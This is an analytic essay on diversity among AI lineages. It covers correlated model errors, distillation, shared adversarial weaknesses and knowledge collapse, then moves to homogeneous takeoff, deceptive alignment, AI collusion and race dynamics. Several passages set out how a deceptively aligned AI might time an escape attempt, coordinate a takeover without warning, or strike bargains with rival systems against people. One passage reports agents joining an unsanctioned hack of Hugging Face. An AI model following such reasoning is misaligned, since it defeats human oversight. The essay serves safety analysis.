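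Forethought estimates that, if there are no destroyers, the benefit from rare good actors levels off at about $10^5$ to $10^6$ powerholders. It bases this on a very rough estimate that between one in four and one in a million people are bodhisattvas.

Moral public goods give another reason to have many powerholders. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* defines these as things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose each person values a dollar spent on such a good at a thousandth of a dollar spent on themselves. Nobody would pay for it alone, but if at least 1,000 people agree to contribute a dollar each, everyone gets back at least as much value as they gave up. In general, if each person values a dollar spent on the good at $m$ times a dollar spent on themselves, a deal needs at least $1/m$ people. Forethought guesses that $m$ lies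 between one in a million and one, so adding people keeps helping until the group reaches about a million.

Diversity may also help people think more carefully about their values, because equals can argue back, whereas a lone dictator may hear only from flatterers. Most of this benefit comes from increasing the number of powerholders from one to between ten and a hundred. Larger groups, up to about $10^4$ people, could still be useful because someone with unusual values might have noticed something important that everyone else missed.

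Forethought's overall estimate of the best number of powerholders is $10^4$ to $10^6$. Forethought gives destroyers less weight than the other considerations because it thinks a single person probably couldn't destroy that much. The author suspects the true optimum is higher, partly because the models leave out fairness and the tendency of illegitimate seizures of power to put bad people in charge. The results also depend heavily on guesses about how common each kind of person is, on whether large groups can make deals, and on the assumption that outcomes keep improving, by the correct values, in proportion to resources. The models also treat powerholders as being as different from each other as two randomly chosen living people, but a small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike.

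The estimate counts people who hold power, so it doesn't give a target for the number of AI lineages. Ten thousand people with different values could all rely on one AI model, and a dictator could own fifty dissimilar ones. Applying the same reasoning to AI lineages would require knowing how often a new lineage produces a safety method that the others can use, and how often it produces a system that nobody can stop.

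## How different are today's AI systems, and do they stay different?

Additional AI lineages protect people less if they tend to fail together, so it matters how alike today's systems are. Most of the evidence comes from giving many language models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Correct answers are less informative, because any two good models will share most of them.

### The same wrong answers

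Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They compared every pair of models within each of two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions.

Each question on Helm has three wrong options, so two models that both answer wrongly would match a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. Some matches had an obvious cause, such as one Meta model being based on another. But a Google model and one from a company called Writer matched 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no published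 connection between them.

They then looked for what made a pair of models more alike. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Their regression implies that two average models from different companies matched on about 60% of their joint errors, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate matched on about 74%.

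Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. It builds on an older one called error consistency. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions by chance ($0.9^2+0.1^2$). If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often they really are both right or both wrong and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the figure expected by chance, error consistency is

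$$k=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

If the figure for these two models is 91%, $k$ is 0.5, which means they show half of the extra agreement possible. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model was.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models in both studies are about two years old or older, so they are better evidence of a trend than of how alike the best systems are today.

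Shared mistakes make it less reliable to have one model check another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge can't detect an error if it holds the same false belief as the model it is marking, so using a judge from another company doesn't guarantee an independent check.

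Differences between models can also help in training. When Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, the stronger models improved by 7.4 percentage points on average, and they tended to improve more on tasks where the two models had been less alike.

### How much agreement is too much?

Both studies mainly compare how similar models are with how similar they would be by chance, given their accuracy. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, co-written by one of Kim's co-authors, objects that this comparison ignores how hard each question is.

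Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each answer 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. Each model is right 60% of the time, so a researcher who knows only that figure would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 52% of questions. The actual figure would be 82% for the easy questions and 58% for the hard ones, or 70% overall. The formula above would then give a $k$ of 0.375, even though the models are unrelated.

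*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* allows for difficulty with a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance that model $j$ gets item $i$ right as

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j+d_i)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how strongly ability affects the result, and $\Phi$ converts the total into a probability. Only agreement beyond this prediction counts as a sign of monoculture. With this change, the correlations on Helm shrank a great deal, and some became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some excess agreement remained. The models there fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who had built them, rather than whether they were better at, say, mathematics or reading.

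The correction can also hide real similarities between models, because it estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, and the correlation appeared only as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any set of answers look independent. A low score may therefore mean either that the models are independent or that they are all very similar.

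If every hospital's AI system misses the same disease, patients suffer whether the systems share a defect or the disease is hard to recognise. The cause of such a correlated failure still matters for the remedy, because a different kind of model may not have the defect but may be no better at recognising a disease that is hard for every model.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) examines how similarity between models affects people subject to automated decisions. It tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four versions of the instructions. The models were clearly similar, but they rarely all wrongly rejected the same person. Even a single model gave somewhat different predictions when the instructions changed. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, however, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview,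 and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been about 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Some of those rejected may just have been unsuitable, since all the firms had the same job description.

Some very high correlations between AI models' errors come from how researchers define an error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions about future events. It defines a model's error as its stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so all three errors for a question include the same outcome. If half the events happened and two forecasters picked probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still have a correlation of about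 0.86. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they are similar.

Researchers can also confuse similar wording with similar ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied code submitted to Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026. Programmers increasingly used 42 as the starting value for random numbers, a habit that comes from a comic novel and that AI assistants seem to have reinforced. Burtch argues that this convergence doesn't show that programmers are solving the problems in the same way.

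### How many independent models is a crowd worth?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similar language models' trading decisions are. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that differed in the gap between a share's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. Each model decided how much to buy or sell.

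A sensible trader buys when the price is below the true value, so some agreement between models is desirable. Ross and colleagues estimated how much of each model's trading the price gap could explain, set that part aside, and measured how strongly the remaining parts were correlated between models. These remainders tend to cancel out when many models trade if they are independent, but push the price in the same direction if they are correlated.

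The effect of correlation follows from the rule for the variance of an average. Let each of $N$ models have a remainder with variance $s^2$, and let the average correlation between two models be $r$. The variance of the sum is $N$ variances plus $N(N-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$ on average. Dividing by $N^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{Ns^2+N(N-1)rs^2}{N^2}=\frac{(1-r)s^2}{N}+rs^2$$

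The term with $N$ in the denominator shrinks as the number of models grows, but $rs^2$ does not, so adding models cannot bring the total below $rs^2$.

Ross and colleagues put the variance of a single model at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies that $r$ is about 0.48. The average of $N$ independent models would have variance $s^2/N$, so the correlated models are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

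independent ones. With these figures, two models are worth 1.4, five are worth 1.7, ten are worth 1.9 and a hundred are worth 2.1. However many such models trade, their average is only about as steady as that of two independent ones.

The correlation was higher between more capable models, and capability explained roughly half of the variation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies does not address the main cause of the problem.

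The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The appendix lists eight models rather than seven, two from each of four companies, so only about three of the 21 pairs can have come from the same company. That is too few to rule out an effect of sharing a company, and Kim and colleagues did find one among the roughly 60,000 pairs on Hugging Face. The 21 pairs also aren't independent observations, since each model appears in six of them.

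The remainders aren't pure error either, because Ross and colleagues set aside only the response to the price gap. If all seven models reacted sensibly to an analyst's warning, that shared reaction would count towards the floor. A higher correlation also raises the floor only if $s^2$ doesn't fall by more, and Ross and colleagues show that correlation rises with capability but not that the floor does. The figure of two independent models describes everyday variation in trading, so it can't be used to estimate how often the same models would share a rare and disastrous flaw.

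In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues simulated a whole market. Prices followed the true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But the result reversed when every trader received eight comments each round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30% too high. The average pricing error in a market with only AI traders was then five to seven times as large as in one with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6's trades moved the price in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 54% for the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for a Gemini model. Each market contained copies of a single AI model, so the experiment didn't test a mixture. But the comments misled all three models, so a mixture of them might not have done much better.

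### What draws lineages together

Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so the models learn the same facts, common misconceptions and ways of framing a question. Developers also copy each other's methods. Most large language models use similar architectures, and companies fine-tune them in similar ways to give answers that people like. Customers narrow the mix further, because each has a reason to pick the most capable model even if everyone would be safer with more variety.

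Distillation makes models similar more directly, since it trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. Chinese companies' alleged copying of Claude is disputed, but many cases of distillation are open and legitimate. For example, DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, so the resulting models combine DeepSeek's work with Alibaba's or Meta's.

A student model can also pick up traits that nobody can see in its training data. In one experiment from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025), researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those numbers, came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour also passed from one model to another, even after the researchers had filtered the data to remove any sign of it. They did not see the effect when the two models had started from different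 base models. That limits how far hidden traits are likely to spread between unrelated lineages, but the risk remains for the many products that developers build on one base model, because inspecting the training data may not reveal which traits those products inherit.

### Weaknesses from a common teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether distillation gives models the same security weaknesses. They asked how many different attacks it takes to defeat a whole group of models, whereas security researchers usually report how often an attack succeeds against one model or whether an attack on one also works on another.

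The measure is the smallest number of inputs needed to defeat a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models. If a single input defeats all six models in a group, the score is 1/6, and the group is a monoculture for that weakness. If each model takes a different input to defeat, the score is 1. Finding the true minimum is impractical for large models, so the researchers searched for inputs that defeat as many of the remaining models as possible. This search can miss a shared weakness, so a group may be easier to defeat than its score suggests.

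They fine-tuned two groups on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and then on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. This is the average number of inputs needed to defeat every model in the group:

| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Five Qwen models and one Llama | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

The scores are these figures divided by the number of models. The more varied group was harder to defeat at the start, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.54. Training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs removed that advantage, and both groups scored 0.51. After training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs, the varied group was ahead again, at 0.48 compared with 0.29. Both groups ended up easier to defeat than at the start, and an attacker then needed fewer than two inputs on average for the group of six.

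Some of this decline may have come from the models becoming weaker individually, since a model that is easy to defeat is more likely to fall to an input aimed at another. But in a separate group of ten small models, the score for defeating 85% of them fell by 15.0% while individual resistance fell by only 5.3%, so individual weakness probably doesn't explain everything. An experiment with 20 small image classifiers also supports this view, because training on one teacher's labels reduced the number of inputs needed to defeat the group but left the individual classifiers about as hard to defeat as before. A comparison with models that each had a different teacher would help separate the effect of sharing a teacher from the effect of further training.

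### Do capable models converge on one picture of the world?

Models might also grow alike without copying, because they are all learning about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A model converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and tends to give related inputs similar numbers. Huh and colleagues compared how vision models represent pictures with how language models represent the captions. They found that the match improved as the models became more capable, and suggested that all such models are converging on one statistical model of reality.

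Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of this convergence came from how it was measured. Large models use longer lists of numbers to represent each input, and some common measures give higher similarity scores to longer lists even when they are unrelated. Large models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. More layers therefore make a high score by chance more likely.

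To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, then measured the similarity again. They did this many times and found the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceeded. If $s$ is the original score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a score of 0.4 becomes 0.14 if $\tau$ is 0.3, and zero if $\tau$ is 0.4 or more.

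Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a standard measure that compares the whole set of representations, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 on another measure, which checks only whether each item has the same nearest neighbours in both models, such as the ten pictures most like a given picture. They concluded that models converge on local relationships but not on an overall structure.

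*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes up two differences between the measures. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, whereas the overall measures depend on them. The paper therefore introduces an overall measure that also ignores distances. It finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items in each model, then counts how many links two models share. This agreement also tended to rise with capability after the correction. When distances had to match too, agreement weakened both locally and overall. So more capable models seem to agree increasingly about which things are related, but much less about how closely.

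How similar models look also depends on the test items. *Dogs aren't Cars* points out that if a test covers many categories, any two competent models will look alike because both can tell a dog from a car. When the test contained only dog breeds, disagreements appeared.

Even if AI systems came to share the same picture of the world, they could still have different goals, so they would not necessarily fail together. Two people can agree about how a bank's security works even if one wants to guard the bank and the other wants to rob it. Convergence is more worrying where the shared picture is wrong, because every system that has it may make the same mistake.

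### What difference remains

Models that process a question in similar ways may still differ in what they do next. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems. They divided each model's layers at the first point where a simple test could detect whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

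The size of that drop is uncertain, because Usama and Chang used one of the measures that Gröger and colleagues criticise, without the correction. Usama and Chang also report that untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Much of the similarity in the early layers could therefore come from how the models are built, or from the measure itself.

Developers can make models differ if they try. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared three groups of image classifiers. Models in the first group differed from each other only in the random numbers at the start of training, those in the second also differed in data and training methods, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. The third group was clearly the hardest to defeat when attackers could make only small changes to the images. Many tasks have many equally accurate models that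 make different predictions about individual cases, but according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), ordinary training often fails to produce this variety unless someone aims for it. Still, models trained in the ordinary way can differ usefully. In the Core War experiment, four different models found a wider range of programs than four copies of one model.

### When models learn from each other's output

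The internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, so future models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. A model that repeatedly trains on its own output gets worse because it loses rare information and has nothing to relearn it from. If most models and the people using them came to rely on AI-written text, this could cause knowledge collapse, in which ideas become less varied and less accurate.

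Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models resist knowledge collapse better than one. They trained either one model on a fixed amount of Wikipedia text, or 2, 4 or 16 copies of that model on equal shares of the same text. Each model then wrote new text. The researchers pooled and shuffled this text, divided it equally among the models, and used it for the next round of training. After every round, they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

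The single model was best at the start because it had seen all the data, but it deteriorated quickly. The 16 models began badly and improved over time. Four models did best on average over the ten rounds. When the researchers extended one experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. Adding 10% real text in each round slowed the decline, but having several models still helped. With a larger model, the single-model system collapsed more severely, so the advantage of having several grew.

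These were tiny models, most with about 125 million parameters, and they learned almost entirely from AI-written text. Developers of real systems keep their older human-written data and filter what they add. The models in the experiment also differed only in which part of the data they received. With 16 models, each trained on a sixteenth of the text, so the models may have lasted longer partly because each round changed them less, not only because they were diverse.

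The experiment still illustrates why a developer might not choose diversity. Putting all the data into one model gave the best results for the first two or three rounds, so a company planning only a couple of model generations ahead would have had no reason to divide the data.

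## If advanced AI systems are alike, would a failure of alignment come without warning?

Models that make the same mistakes might also turn out to be misaligned together. Some AI safety researchers expect this during takeoff, the period when AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They call a takeoff homogeneous if the AI systems in use are similar, especially in how well aligned they are. A homogeneous takeoff could still be slow and involve many companies.

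### Why the first system might set the pattern

The argument for a homogeneous takeoff is mainly about cost. Training an advanced system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer that has trained one can afford to run many copies. It will probably adapt those copies to new tasks instead of training a new system for each. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license the system than to build a rival. A few, such as a government that doesn't want to depend on another country's AI, will build their own. But a failed training run is expensive, so they will probably copy whatever worked for the first developer.

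The similarity could then last for generations of AI systems, because developers will use each system to help build the next. If the first system is aligned and good at alignment research, its successors should be aligned too, but if it is misaligned and hides this, it could pass its goals on to its successors. Small and careless developers will eventually be able to build something as capable as the first system, but by then the leading systems may be so far ahead that these later ones pose little danger.

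Military aircraft followed a similar pattern. Almost all fighters in the First World War were biplanes and almost all those in the Second were monoplanes, whichever country built them. But uncertainty can lead even a single project to try different designs. The Manhattan Project developed two kinds of atomic bomb at once because its scientists weren't sure which would work better.

Some technical evidence also supports the argument. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that as neural networks get larger, the differences between the predictions of separately trained networks grow and then shrink. So two developers who train large models in the same way may get very similar models. But similar predictions don't prove similar goals, and nobody knows how small the remaining differences would have to be for the models to both be aligned or both be misaligned.

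### Does the same algorithm mean the same alignment?

If the argument is right, aligned and misaligned systems will rarely coexist, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the first advanced system is aligned. In the earlier calculation, the similarity between systems lowers the chance that at least one fails and raises the chance that they all do.

Similarity among AI systems would also remove some dangers. People with aligned systems wouldn't have to fight or bargain with misaligned ones. Systems that share most of their weights might cooperate easily, which would make destructive conflicts between them less likely.

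Critics reply that the cost argument shows only that systems will share an algorithm. Developers will fine-tune them on different data for different tasks, and alignment may depend on that fine-tuning. A system that schedules meetings and one that manages investments could start from the same model and end up aligned to different degrees.

Supporters answer that fine-tuning will matter less as models become more general. If a model can already do every task, fine-tuning only has to specify which one to do, and that probably won't change the model's ultimate goals. The experiments in *Subliminal Learning* count against this, since fine-tuning on harmless-looking data passed on misaligned behaviour.

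A rival developer might also copy the first developer's training method but skimp on the alignment work, if that work costs money and doesn't improve the product. Supporters think most companies would copy both, since every developer wants a system that does what it is supposed to do. Some critics also expect most systems to end up about equally well aligned, but because people work at it rather than because the systems share an algorithm.

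Similarity also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Humans are built much alike and still go to war. Even two identical AI systems could conflict if each were trying to get the same piece of land for its own user. Supporters accept this, but they expect such conflicts to resemble disputes between people who have AI assistants, with fewer extreme threats than a misaligned system might make.

### Would there be a warning?

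The most disputed part of the argument is about deceptively aligned systems, which behave well in training only because they are waiting for a chance to pursue other goals. If people are lucky, one of these systems might act too early and do limited harm, which would give them a warning.

One reason for an AI system to act early is that its developer is about to replace it. Suppose an attempt to escape human control has a 10% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year, but the developer will replace the system next month. The system might as well take the 10% chance if its replacement will have different goals, since waiting would achieve nothing. But if the replacement will have the same goals, the system does better by leaving the attempt to the replacement.

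A rival misaligned system creates similar pressure, because it might act first. If all the misaligned systems have the same goals, this pressure disappears too. They could wait and then act together when people could no longer recover.

Critics answer that people could learn of the danger in several ways:

- A system that is too incompetent to count as either aligned or misaligned does something bad, and it becomes clear that a more capable version would do worse.
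- A misaligned system tries to deceive people, and they catch it.
- A misaligned system that is about to lose its place tries a plan that will probably fail.
- Researchers convincingly demonstrate that a system is misaligned.
- Another AI system exposes it.

Critics say AI systems clearly need to differ for only one kind of warning, in which one system exposes another. Supporters think similarity also makes failed deceptions and desperate plans rarer, because a coordinated attempt is less likely to fail and a system whose successors share its goals loses less by being replaced. They agree that similarity has little effect on laboratory demonstrations, but they don't count these as warnings because nobody gets hurt.

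So the two sides partly disagree about what counts as a warning. The critics' broader definition makes sense if a laboratory result can persuade experts and then politicians, but the supporters' narrower one is more relevant if only visible harm will make people act.

Assuming that AI improves gradually and that nobody solves the problem first, one critic roughly estimated a 95% chance of an incident with minor damage, a 90% chance of something comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, a 60% chance of an incident with major damage, and a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world.

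AI systems could take over without warning even if their abilities grew slowly, though critics also argue that this would require a sudden jump from barely being able to deceive anyone to being able to coordinate a revolt. Sailors planning a mutiny can gain support gradually and still give the captain no warning, because they keep quiet until they think they can win. Similarly, AI systems might learn to hide their intentions and judge their chances before they are able to take over, and their first serious attempt could then succeed.

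The critic who gave the odds accepted that this could happen with a takeover, but still expected smaller deceptions to come first, since people deceive each other about many things besides mutiny. That expectation seems right. Similarity between systems probably makes some warnings less likely, but a single capable system could also wait for a good opportunity, so the ability to hide misalignment matters more than similarity.

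There has already been a warning of sorts involving similar systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that many agents from one developer, OpenAI, had joined an unsanctioned effort to hack Hugging Face. This shows that similar agents can coordinate, but not that different ones would have refused. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning and thinks it might be the last.

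### Would different systems keep each other in check?

If AI systems differ in their alignment, the aligned ones might restrain the others. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new advanced system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single system came to dominate, it would probably not be aligned, but if there were many systems, about a tenth of them would be. People might also form coalitions with unaligned systems, much as small countries gain influence through alliances with larger ones.

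Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that many systems would be safer than one, though they warn that people could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AI systems. Their conclusion depends on alignment varying from one system to the next. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one of 50 independent systems is aligned is 99.5%. If all 50 are aligned or misaligned together, the chance is still 10%, so having many systems doesn't help. Even if the systems are independent, about five aligned ones would face 45 misaligned ones.

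The systems also need enough time to defend themselves. Suppose the first system needs time $A$ to prepare an attack that would permanently disable its rivals. The second system starts its development later by a lag $L$ and needs time $D$ to prepare a defence. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first system ends up dominant if

$$A<L+D$$

For example, suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defence takes three. If the second system is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 18 and both systems survive. If it is 60 days behind, the attack comes first. So different lineages can keep each other in check only if none of them gets too far ahead.

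### An experiment with subversive agents

Other researchers would deliberately keep some systems misaligned. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, propose an ecosystem of competing AI agents with different goals, in which no agent can dominate because the others counterbalance it. They call this agentic neurodivergence.

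Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues start from a proof that perfect alignment is impossible. Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. They imagine an AI agent that runs some program internally and whose answers settle down only if that program stops. A method that could tell whether any agent's answers would settle down could also solve Turing's problem, so no such method can exist.

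The proof rules out only a method that works for every possible agent. Engineers can still prove that a particular program behaves as intended, especially if they designed it to be easy to check. The same reasoning applies to groups of agents, since no general method could tell, for every group, whether it would restrain itself.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also argue that the chance of all the agents becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. This is true only if the agents fail independently, and it doesn't help if one harmful agent is enough to cause a disaster.

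To test their proposal, they held debates on ten questions, such as whether to ban factory farming and whether countries should adopt a universal basic income. One group of models, which they call proprietary, included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. A human expert joined this group's debates to provoke the models and try to change their opinions. The other group consisted of open models, two of which, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, were instructed to be subversive. The participants took turns, and each debate ended after 50 comments, 45 minutes or three repetitive turns in a row. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

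The researchers measured the stability of an agent's opinion with the index

$$0.4\,m+0.3\,c+0.3\,s$$

where $m$, $c$ and $s$ show how little a comment differs from earlier ones in meaning, complexity and emotional tone. They counted a change of opinion when the index fell below a threshold, which they set between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the debate.

This index can count a change of style as a change of opinion. Suppose an agent repeats its view almost exactly ($m=0.9$) but in a much simpler style ($c=0.5$) and a gloomier tone ($s=0.4$). The index is then 0.63, which counts as a change of opinion if the threshold is 0.7 and the agent's previous comment scored above it.

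By this measure, the proprietary models rarely changed their opinions and the open models often did. The proprietary models' comments formed at most five clusters of similar meaning, compared with more than twelve for the open models. The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the open models' diversity makes the ecosystem more resilient. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) explains that models which are hard to push into harmful positions would also be hard to correct if they were already misaligned.

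The experiment doesn't show that such an ecosystem would be safer. One group faced a human provocateur and the other faced two AI agents, so the difference between the groups may have come from the type of provocation. More importantly, the measured influence went in the wrong direction. The subversive agents swayed the others, and two of the open models often agreed with them. The experiment tracked changes of opinion only in the other agents, so it couldn't show whether the group had persuaded the subversive ones.

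The stakes were also unrealistic. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe a simulated environment with resources and possible conflicts, but their results come from what the agents wrote in the debates, and no agent had to stop another from doing something harmful. A model that is easily persuaded might be easier to correct, but it might also be bad at stopping other models from causing harm.

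### Making collusion difficult

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a more careful case for using AI systems to check each other. Drexler argues that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of systems without trusting any one of them. As *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes it, some systems would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would then choose a plan, specialised agents would carry it out, and yet other systems would monitor the work.

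This fails if the systems secretly cooperate against people. Drexler argues that such collusion is not inevitable, because designers can choose conditions that make it difficult:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | A single refusal can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
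| Any two systems can communicate | Information passes only through a few channels |
| They interact repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each makes a single decision and sees little of what others do |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They know little about their situation |

Suppose ten systems review a dangerous plan and any one of them can expose it. If each has an independent 80% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that they all do is about 11%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 80%.

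Many of these conditions don't require several lineages. A developer could give copies of one model different tasks and information and prevent them from communicating. But the copies would still share a history and perhaps hidden goals, so using models from different lineages should make collusion harder.

The conditions are also easier to arrange within one organisation than in the wider world, where agents from rival companies might deal with each other for years and communicate freely over the internet. Drexler's argument therefore supports using several lineages in a carefully designed system more than it supports leaving rival systems to police each other.

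### Bargains that leave people out

Sceptics doubt that these conditions would work on systems much more intelligent than people. Even rivals with different goals can gain by cooperating. Suppose two AI systems each want control of all the world's resources. Each values that outcome at 1 and values people staying in charge at 0. If they take over together and toss a coin for the resources, each has an expected value of 0.5, so each would prefer this to helping people stay in charge.

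The bargain would be worthless to them only if their goals were exact opposites, so that each valued the other's victory at −1. The coin toss would then be worth $0.5\times 1+0.5\times(-1)=0$, the same as leaving people in charge. But nobody knows how to train two neural networks to have exactly opposite goals.

Drexler's supporters reply that people can offer bargains too. A system might expose a conspiracy if it expected its partner to betray it later, or if people would shut down every system that had kept quiet. Systems that only answer questions may have no long-term goals to bargain over. Sceptics answer that very capable systems might predict each other's behaviour well enough to cooperate without communicating, while people couldn't predict it well enough to join the deal.

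Restrictions on communication should therefore be more useful against systems that people can still test and understand than against systems that far surpass them. Training AI systems to catch each other lying also has a drawback, since it teaches them about deception. Some sceptics would rather build a system for a narrow engineering task and shut it down if it started reasoning about other minds.

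Checks can also fail without collusion if the AI systems that run them share a blind spot. Judge models already give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

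## Do more lineages make coordination and oversight harder?

If people can't rely on AI systems to check each other, they have to agree on limits and inspect the systems themselves. Racing between developers and the number of parties that have to agree both make this harder, and both problems come mainly from having many developers. Inspection is a burden mainly because the systems differ from each other.

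### How a race lowers safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race in which $n$ teams try to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c-s$ finishes first. Its system then works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$.

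A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. The teams don't mind who wins if $e$ is 0, and think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster if $e$ is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and $\mu$. When $\mu$ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so they all choose the same $s$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\epsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\epsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing to a rival, so the gain is $\epsilon se/\mu$. But the team would have won anyway in $1/n$ of cases, and in those it has added $\epsilon$ to the chance of disaster, which costs it $\epsilon/n$. The gain and the cost balance when

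$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to the maximum of 1. Safety falls as $n$ grows because a team that will probably lose has less reason to worry about the dangers of its own system.

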